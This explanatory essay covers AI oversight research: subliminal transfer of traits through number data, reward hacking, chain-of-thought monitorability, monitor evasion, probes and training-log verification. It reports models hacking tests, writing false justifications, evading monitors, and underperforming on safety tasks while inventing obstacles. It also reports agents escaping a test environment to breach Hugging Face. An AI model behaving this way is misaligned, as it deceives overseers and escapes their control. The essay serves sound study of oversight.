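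To test whether the examples contained a signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, though, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in. They concluded that the readable content of the reasoning was at least partly responsible. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so a model-specific signal may have added to it.

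The researchers had not trained a model on the programs without the reasoning, and they agreed this would be a valuable test. They had seen the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The multiple-choice version needed no judge, so undetected hacks are unlikely to have caused the result. They also said this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models hack today.

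Process supervision would have given an overseer a chance to reject the suspicious reasoning. She would have had much less evidence if the examples had contained only numbers.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model, the *teacher*, a trait such as a love of owls by prompting it or training it further. They had the teacher continue sequences of numbers and discarded any reply that wasn't in a strict numerical format. Then they trained a *student*, a copy of the original model without the trait, on the remaining numbers.

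The student came to share the teacher's preference, an effect Cloud and colleagues call *subliminal learning*. With GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a summary of the version published in *Nature*.

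They also used a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers. Its student gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from the training data. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only examples with correct answers and no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

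Cloud and colleagues looked for signs of the traits by reading examples and asking language models to classify them, but neither method worked reliably. They also found that the numbers usually affected only students built on the same base model as the teacher. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers had carried a message about owls that any reader could understand, the Qwen student should have learned it too.

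### Why copying one output can change another

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified case. The teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training changes the teacher's parameters slightly. The student then takes one sufficiently small step of gradient descent towards reproducing the teacher's output on some input. Whatever the input, this step either moves the student towards the teacher or is at right angles to the teacher's change, as Madl (2026) puts it in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*.

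The idea of the proof is to approximate the model by a linear one near the shared start. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student minimises the squared difference, its step is proportional to *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ. Whether this points towards the teacher depends on the sign of

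> Δ<sup>T</sup>*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖<sup>2</sup>,

which is a squared length and can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training didn't change the copied output, at least in the linear approximation. If the teacher acquired Δ by taking a small gradient step towards loving owls, a student that moves in the direction of Δ will also love owls slightly more.

A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, is enough to show this. Suppose its liking for owls is *a* + *b*, and its output on a number task is 2*a* − *b*. Both learning rates are 0.1.

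| | *a* | *b* | Liking for owls | Number output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, after one step towards liking owls | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student, after one step towards the teacher's number output | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The student has copied only numbers, and *b* has moved in the wrong direction, but it now likes owls more. If a differently built student had the number output *b* − 2*a*, copying the same 0.1 would move it to *a* = −0.02 and *b* = 0.01, so it would like owls less. In a real network, the starting parameters determine how each parameter affects each output, so the theorem requires the teacher and student to start with the same parameters.

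The theorem doesn't cover much of what happens in the language experiments. A teacher that has only been given a prompt has the same parameters as the student, so Δ is zero and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Students are also trained for many steps, and the theorem covers only the first.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. Kitkana and Arora trained a teacher on digits, then trained a student with the same initial weights to copy only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit in training, but it classified about 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

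At each step, Kitkana and Arora measured the cosine between the direction that copied the spare outputs and the direction that improved digit classification. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. So in this network, the mechanism in the theorem continued well beyond the first step.

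The linear approximation eventually fails. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that, in similar networks, students did worse once the teacher had moved far from their shared starting point.

### How dependable is the effect?

Researchers have reproduced subliminal learning several times, but its strength varies greatly. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed it for animals in a Qwen model and extended it to politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher prompted to love Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. But some Qwen students, including those whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs and tigers, became less likely to name their teacher's favourite. Mistral's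 Ministral8B showed almost no effect.

The effect also depends on the training method. Most of these experiments use *LoRA*, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters.

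Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect while training all the parameters, so LoRA isn't necessary. But their model had only 160 million parameters, compared with about 7 billion in the Qwen model that Nief and colleagues used, so it is less certain whether full training produces the effect in large chat models.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a teacher's preference for a target animal can pass to a student that started from different parameters. They compared each student with students whose teachers had no preference. When teacher and student were the same model, the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every comparison student did in 97% of runs. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their original training data in a different order, it still did so in 19% of runs. The typical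 gain in those runs was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when teacher and student were the same model.

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a student based on Llama, Meta's model, did so in a few percent. The Llama student had never named cats in 1,000 answers before training, so some of the preference did transfer. Cloud and colleagues' original claim that the effect occurs only with a shared base model was therefore too strong, but a shared base makes the effect much larger.

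### What an overseer could have noticed

An overseer who read the reasoning in the coding experiment could have seen much of the problem, but she could read all the training data in the number experiments and still miss it. A single list such as "285, 574, 384" might come from a teacher model with a preference for owls or from one without it.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from an ordinary teacher's. Given one of each, it would tell which was which about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

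The evidence is easier to find in a large dataset than in one list. Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in their smallest models, but only 5 to 36% in four larger ones. An auditor with comparable numbers from an ordinary teacher might notice such a difference in frequencies, though it wouldn't tell her what trait to expect.

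An auditor can also use a model to search for the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's prompt from the numbers, even when a student trained on them doesn't pick up the trait. The data therefore contains the information, although people and ordinary classifiers can't detect it. But recovering a short prompt about an animal is easier than finding an unknown tendency trained into a teacher.

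Madl shows how a word filter can fail. He trained student models to imitate a teacher model's probabilities for the next word, but left one company's name out of the comparison. The students' probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, because the teacher's preference had also changed the probabilities of related words. An auditor could find this by checking which words the finished model makes unusually likely.

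Madl also transferred *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with people even when they are wrong. He left out the words that mark agreement and correction, but students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it. He argues that for such behaviour, developers have to control the sources of the training data and the teacher, because checks on the finished model may reveal nothing.

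This amounts to a history specification for training data. A commenter on the coding experiment similarly proposed treating everything a model writes under a prompt that encourages bad behaviour as contaminated, at least for training models of the same family. A developer can follow this rule without recognising contamination in any particular example, but she has to know which prompt and model produced each example.

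### Choosing the prompt for training

The coding experiment also suggests a remedy, because honest examples reduced hacking when the researchers left the prompt in. A simplified calculation shows why the prompt might matter. When a model chooses between two options and training reinforces its choice, the gradient on its preference for that option is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability it already gave the option. Suppose the model thinks about bypassing a faulty test with probability 0.8 when told to pass the tests, and 0.1 otherwise. The gradient from training on such a thought is then proportional to 0.2 with the prompt and 0.9 without it.

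*Inoculation prompting* deals with bad examples that a developer can't remove from the training data. During training, she adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and she leaves it out when people use the model. Since the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, training on the examples should change the model's behaviour less in other situations.

*Recontextualisation* means producing examples under one prompt and training on them under another. The researchers used it to make a model worse, but a developer can do the opposite by asking for honest solutions when generating the examples, then training on them with a prompt that permits hacking. The model would then learn to behave honestly even when its instructions don't require it.

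In the coding experiment, inoculation (leaving the hack-encouraging prompt in while training on hacks) led to less hacking than training on the same kind of examples without the prompt, but still more than before training. With honest examples, leaving the prompt in worked better than removing it for every model the researchers tried. However, a model that learns to write honest code when told to hack is learning to ignore an instruction. That is desirable here, but the developer might not want the model to ignore legitimate instructions too.

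A trait may also remain in the model and appear only under the training prompt. In a study of subliminal learning, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, under a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. In one setting, the student named wolves in 97.9% of answers with that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. An evaluator who tested the student only with Qwen's usual prompt would have found almost no sign of the preference.

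## Can an overseer read how an output was produced?

An evaluator who has a model's parameters, the prompt and the tokens that the software picked can repeat the calculation that produced an output, apart from rounding differences, and record every number in it. But the record consists of billions of unlabelled numbers, and she may learn little from it.

To study a single run, overseers use both the model's chain of thought and its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each token. The chain of thought is much easier to read, but it may leave out some of the model's work.

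### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reports the real causes of the output. *Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating, from its reasoning and actions. The monitor is usually another language model.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, points out that a faithful text in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. An unfaithful text can also be useful to a monitor. Suppose a model writes "quick fix" before every program that cheats on its tests, but would have cheated without writing it. The phrase doesn't explain the cheating, but a monitor that searches for it will catch every case.

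Guan and colleagues argue that overseers usually need only monitorability. That is enough for an engineer who wants to block a harmful command, because she needs to know that the command is coming but not why. It is less helpful to a lender that is forbidden to consider an applicant's religion. That rule is about the cause of the decision, so the monitor has to judge whether religion influenced it, which is hard unless the model's reasoning text is faithful on that point.

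Researchers often test faithfulness by planting hints. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about how to answer test questions, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

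These percentages may understate how faithful the reasoning was. Exame also describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

### How to score a monitor

If only 1% of runs involve cheating, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. Guan and colleagues avoid rewarding such a monitor by using the product

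> true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it clears. A monitor that never flags anything scores 0 × 1 = 0. One that decides by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that gets 99% of each kind right scores about 0.98. The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so researchers can compare models that cheat at different rates.

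For the same reason, it leaves out the burden of false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves cheating. In a million runs, the monitor that scores 0.98 will catch 99 of the 100 cheating runs and also flag about 10,000 honest ones.

To calculate the score, researchers need to know which runs really had the property. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test:

- *Intervention tests* change one thing and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. In one test, the prompt warns that the developer won't deploy the model if it shows advanced cybersecurity knowledge. The monitor has to detect that the warning influenced the answer.
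- *Process tests* use problems with only a few valid solutions. If every correct solution needs one of a few theorems, the monitor looks for evidence that the model used one of them. A model that remembers the answer from training would break this assumption.
- *Outcome-property tests* use tasks whose results give the behaviour away. If a coding task is impossible but the model passes its tests, it must have subverted the tests.

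### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) summarises results from 13 monitorability evaluations in 24 test environments. The monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking, and the researchers varied what it could see. In almost every setting, the monitor did much better with only the chain of thought than with only the tool calls, their results and the final answer. It generally did best when it could see all of these.

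This makes sense for agents, because an agent may state the purpose of an ambiguous command in the reasoning before it. A monitor's judgements also improved faster with more thinking time when it could read the reasoning.

Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore get more readable reasoning by replacing a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model is slightly less capable and uses more computing power, a sacrifice OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. The size of the tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each size of model only once, and one model didn't fit the trend.

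They also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint. This helped, but mostly because the monitor could read the model's reasoning about them. The model's replies alone helped less.

Monitorability varied widely and was very low on a test called Scruples, which checks whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Exame reports that in a later OpenAI study, six models wrote down this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI analysed. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

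In April 2026, OpenAI released some of the evaluations and the code for the score, which lets other researchers repeat part of the work.

### Can a model control what it writes?

A chain of thought would be poor evidence of how an output was produced if a model could write anything there and still do the task. OpenAI calls this ability *controllability*. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes how researchers measured it with over 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word.

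The researchers tested 13 models. OpenAI reports that current frontier models followed the instructions in their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum from the same study, 36.1%, for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models followed the instructions much more often when they applied to final answers, between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

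The models often noted their failures. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote in its reasoning that this was a mistake, and then used the word four more times.

Larger models had more control in the two open-weight families the researchers compared, but control fell as models reasoned longer. In one small model, reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced control more than tenfold. Telling models that somebody was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points.

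The test measures whether a model can follow an instruction about its reasoning, not whether it would try to mislead anyone. Writing in lowercase is also much easier than concealing a plan. OpenAI therefore proposed controllability as an early warning, and began reporting it for new models with GPT-5.4 Thinking. That model scored 0.3% on reasoning chains of 10,000 characters.

### When graders see the reasoning by accident

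Training can change a chain of thought even when its controllability is low. If graders reward or penalise its contents, training favours text that graders like, even when the model's behaviour is no better. This happened in an experiment described in The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*.

OpenAI had therefore committed itself not to grade the reasoning of its leading models directly. This is a history specification about training, and the finished model doesn't show whether the developer kept to it. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that graders had seen chains of thought by accident:

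| Models | Training in which a grader could see the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in an earlier error | Less than 0.01% of attempts, mostly near the end of training |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of attempts |

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed both companies' disclosures. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds the older case of Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid grading the chain of thought.

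Redwood thought Anthropic could have caught the large error by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of attempts were affected, the sample would have a 99.98% chance of including at least one of them. For the error that affected fewer than one attempt in 10,000, the chance would be at most 1%. Redwood also suggested an automatic check, in which the developer changes only the reasoning in an attempt and sees whether the grader's score changes.

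The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI later built a system to detect graded reasoning, ran it on its past training and found cases there too.

OpenAI then investigated whether the grading had done any harm. Its main findings, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, were that letting the grader see the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to its scores, and that the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its monitorability unaffected, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

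The Redwood reviewer wrote that this removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. His remaining concern was about rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalises it only in those cases. The model might learn to leave out such remarks while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same. The remarks would appear in 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts, or 15 in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). He put the chance that the grading had suppressed evidence of this general kind at about 3%.

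Even a small effect could matter because the training was large. Redwood assumed, for illustration, that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training used ten trillion tokens and that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the affected scores. That would leave 1.5 billion tokens under pressure. OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out a 1% effect, because two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree more often than that anyway.

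In OpenAI's experiments, more training of this kind left the reasoning largely unchanged. The reviewer found the experiments compelling for the properties they measured, but rare admissions may respond differently. He also warned against focusing only on accidental grading. Training on a model's final answers can affect how it reasons, and new models partly learn from the outputs of older ones, so they may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. He thought either effect could matter more than the tiny share of training affected by the accident.

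### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The early warning sign appeared in September 2026. On tasks with reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, which cites Astra's system card. GPT-5.4's earlier figure of 0.3% isn't directly comparable because it came from longer chains, which are harder to control.

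OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, states that the model is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning.

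OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor detects 90 of them. If Astra receives 45 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the same detection rate, or 100 times with a detection rate of 45%. OpenAI's other alignment tests support its view that Astra is better aligned, but they can't show how much of the fall in flags came from better behaviour.

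An independent review also found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret", according to the technology news site The Stack. In long simulated cyberattacks run as tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines what affects controllability and how well a model can reason without writing anything down. It reports that models which predict text better after their initial training, before any reinforcement learning, also reason better without a chain of thought. Some changes to the architecture also improved this kind of reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. In results from March, reinforcement learning had reduced controllability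 in a small model trained on mathematics, so the effect must depend on the model or the training.

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Neither of the study's two measures tests monitorability directly. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. But if a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a monitor may have nothing to read.

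The decline has continued in at least some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in these tests. He added that monitors can still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts when they have access to both reasoning and actions.

However, monitors don't always do better when they see a model's reasoning as well as its actions. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of simulated runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The true positive rate in the monitorability score therefore fell from 0.81 to 0.49, whereas OpenAI had usually found the opposite effect the year before.

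OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or an explanation. A plausible written justification might have persuaded the monitor. AISI warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with another company's model as the monitor would show whether using a monitor from the same family affected the result.

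An overseer therefore needs to measure, for each pair of models, how much reading the reasoning adds to seeing the actions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* calls this *uplift* and includes it among four indicators developers should publish. The paper also reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

Developers may be able to recover some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Monitorability improved in each of three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The method uses no monitor in training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. But it still trains the reasoning text, and it rewards text that predicts the output whether or not that text gives the real reasons. A lender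 with a rule about religion could end up with reasoning that reliably predicts each rejection but leaves religion out.

### A sensor that reads "safe"

Activations don't depend on what a model chooses to write. Suppose an AI system runs a vault and learns to choose actions after which a sensor reads "safe". The sensor might read "safe" because the object is in the vault or because the system has altered the sensor, and the system gets the same reward in both cases. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, described a similar problem in which the object is a diamond.

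The next year, Christiano proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which flags an output when the mechanism that produced it differs from the one that produced trusted examples. For the vault, the trusted examples could be runs after which people opened the door and checked.

A simple model shows how this might work. Suppose the system contains two signals. *P* is 1 when it expects the object to be present, and *T* is 1 when it expects an altered sensor. It predicts a "safe" reading if either signal is 1. In all the trusted examples, *T* was 0. To test a new prediction, the overseer sets *T* back to 0 and repeats the calculation:

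| Situation | *P* | *T* | Predicted reading | Prediction with *T* set to 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object present, sensor working | 1 | 0 | Safe | Safe | Pass |
| Object gone, sensor altered | 0 | 1 | Safe | Not safe | Flag |
| Object present, sensor altered | 1 | 1 | Safe | Safe | Pass |

When the object is gone, the prediction depends on a mechanism that played no part in the trusted examples, so the overseer flags it. When the object is present, the prediction "safe" is true and the usual mechanism is enough to explain it, even though the system altered the sensor. An overseer who cares only about the object can accept this. If altering the sensor is also forbidden, she has to flag *T* whenever it is 1.

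A simpler detector would flag any activations that are far from the usual ones. It would catch both cases of tampering. But if all the trusted examples came from the daytime, it would also raise an alarm the first time the system worked at night, because darkness changes the activations without changing the reason for the prediction.

Real networks don't have signals labelled *P* and *T*, so researchers have to find a set of activations that accounts for the trusted predictions, then check whether the same set accounts for a new one. It is hard to decide how broadly to define the mechanism. If a lock protected the object in every trusted example and a guard protects it today, a narrow definition will produce a false alarm. A very broad definition, such as "the system expects a safe reading", will also cover the altered sensor.

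The system must also not have altered the sensor in any of the trusted examples, or altering it would look normal. If somebody else altered the sensor without the system noticing, *T* would be 0 and *P* might be 1. The detector would then miss the theft, but this case is outside the informed oversight problem, which concerns only what the system noticed.

Redwood Research built four text-based datasets for a related problem in 2023. Each gave a model several measurements of an outcome, and the task was to detect whether good readings came from a good outcome or from tampering. Redwood's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers knew which measurements were false in these tests, but they wouldn't know this for a new kind of tampering.

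### Probes during training

Developers more often use *probes*, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. The developer fits the weights to labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. The model has to calculate its activations anyway, so each check takes very little extra computation.

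Unlike the vault detector, a probe needs examples of the bad behaviour. It learns whatever separates those examples from the others, so if all the deceptive examples are about money, it may react to money rather than deception. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that its probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when it allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. Apollo still considered them inadequate as a robust defence.

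In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that year, OpenAI made the first layer of its monitoring for advanced training runs a set of probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the expanded system uses these probes to inspect every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If an alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

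The layers are necessary because the chance that a probe raises a false alarm grows with the length of the run. If a probe raises a false alarm on one token in a million, independently each time, a run of 100,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one. A second model can dismiss many of these false alarms before a person has to review them.

OpenAI estimated that the whole monitoring system adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The probes probably account for little of that, since the investigators are language models that read long transcripts.

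OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already knew about this incident when it ran the test. In a new case in September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured service. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

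The September case is better evidence because nobody had chosen it as a test. But both results are for the whole system, so they don't show whether the probes detected anything that a log of network connections would have missed. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the system with and without probes and publish how many real incidents each version caught and how many false alarms it raised.

### When nobody knows the real mechanism

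All these scores depend on researchers knowing, for at least some runs, what the model did and why. Researchers can learn something from intervention tests without that knowledge. Suppose a model in the cybersecurity test answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without the warning and 60 with it. If the warning never turns a wrong answer into a right one, it accounts for 20 of the 40 wrong answers, but researchers can't tell which 20. If a monitor flags none of the 40, they can still conclude that it missed about 20 cases.

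OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist when it worked on safety research. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the misalignment monitors didn't flag the behaviour. The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities work. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as capabilities work, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

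The comparison is good evidence that the description affected Astra's performance, but it doesn't show why. Mowshowitz treats the result as a form of sabotage. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits Williams's explanation but doesn't rule out Mowshowitz's. When the model's reasoning gave any sign that it would underperform, the sign was usually only a brief ethical doubt.

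Reasoning that openly describes cheating is strong evidence of it, especially if the actions match. The absence of such reasoning is harder to interpret. Suppose a model cheats in 2% of runs and never mentions cheating in honest ones. If it mentions cheating in 90% of the runs where it cheats, the chance that it cheated in a run with no mention is only 0.2%. If it does so in 30% of them, the chance is 1.4%, and the overseer has learned very little from the lack of a mention. She needs to know which rate applies, and she can learn that only from runs where she has some other way to detect cheating.

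An overseer can test activations in a way she can't test written reasoning, by changing a signal, repeating the calculation and seeing whether the output changes. If it does, the signal affected the output, and she doesn't need labelled examples to show this. But she still doesn't know what the signal means. She would have known if developers had been able to build systems with understandable workings, as Christiano hoped early on.

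She could alter some sensors herself and see which signals respond. That would help her recognise the kinds of tampering she thought of trying. With an unfamiliar kind, she may learn only that the latest "safe" was produced differently from all those she has checked. If she can't open the vault, she has to decide whether to stop the system without knowing what the difference means.

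## How can outsiders verify how a model or an output was made?

A developer's staff can read and change a model's activations. Outsiders usually receive only an output, or at most a finished model, along with the developer's account of how it was made. A verifier who doesn't trust that account and couldn't watch the work can still check parts of the account if the developer committed to the details before knowing what would be checked.

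A developer can publish a file's *cryptographic hash*, a short string that a computer calculates from the file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The hash doesn't reveal the file, but if the developer later hands over a different file, its hash won't match the published one.

A single hash can cover a whole training log. With 1,024 saved files, for example, the developer hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the *Merkle root*, remains. To show later that a file was in the set, the developer reveals that file and ten hashes. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, records one Merkle root for each pass through the data.

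A *digital signature* shows who made the commitment. Only someone with the secret key can produce it, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

### Re-running parts of the training

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed the kind of training log that a developer might alter to fake the deletion of a record. The log contains *checkpoints* (the parameters saved at regular intervals), the data used at each step, a hash of that data, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

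The verifier re-runs the segment between two checkpoints and compares her result with the second one. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a compact definition. Let θ<sub>*i*</sub> be the parameters at checkpoint *i*, *x<sub>i</sub>* the data used next and *g* the training procedure. The log is valid if, for every *i*,

> *d*(θ<sub>*i*+1</sub>, *g*(θ<sub>*i*</sub>, *x<sub>i</sub>*)) ≤ ε,

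where *d* measures the distance between two sets of parameters and ε is the tolerance.

Checking every segment would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier takes a sample. Suppose the log has 1,000 segments, of which the developer falsified 10, and she re-runs 100 at random. She misses the fraud only if all 10 are among the 900 segments that she leaves out. The probability of that is

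> 900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35,

so she catches him about 65% of the time, for a tenth of the computing power that training took. To raise this to 95%, she would have to re-run about 260 segments. If he had falsified 50 segments, 100 checks would almost certainly catch him, but if he had falsified only one, they would catch him 10% of the time.

An attacker may need only one segment. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points can be enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

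Jia and colleagues re-run the largest updates in each pass through the data rather than a random sample, because honest training tends to change the weights in small steps, and a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints needs a large update somewhere to connect them. This saves computing power, but it also gives a forger who knows the rule a reason to keep falsified updates small.

The verifier also has to check where the first checkpoint came from. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen, fully trained model for a few more steps and claim that its original weights were a lucky random start. Jia and colleagues therefore require either a statistical test that the starting values look random or, if training began from an existing model, a separate proof of how that model was trained.

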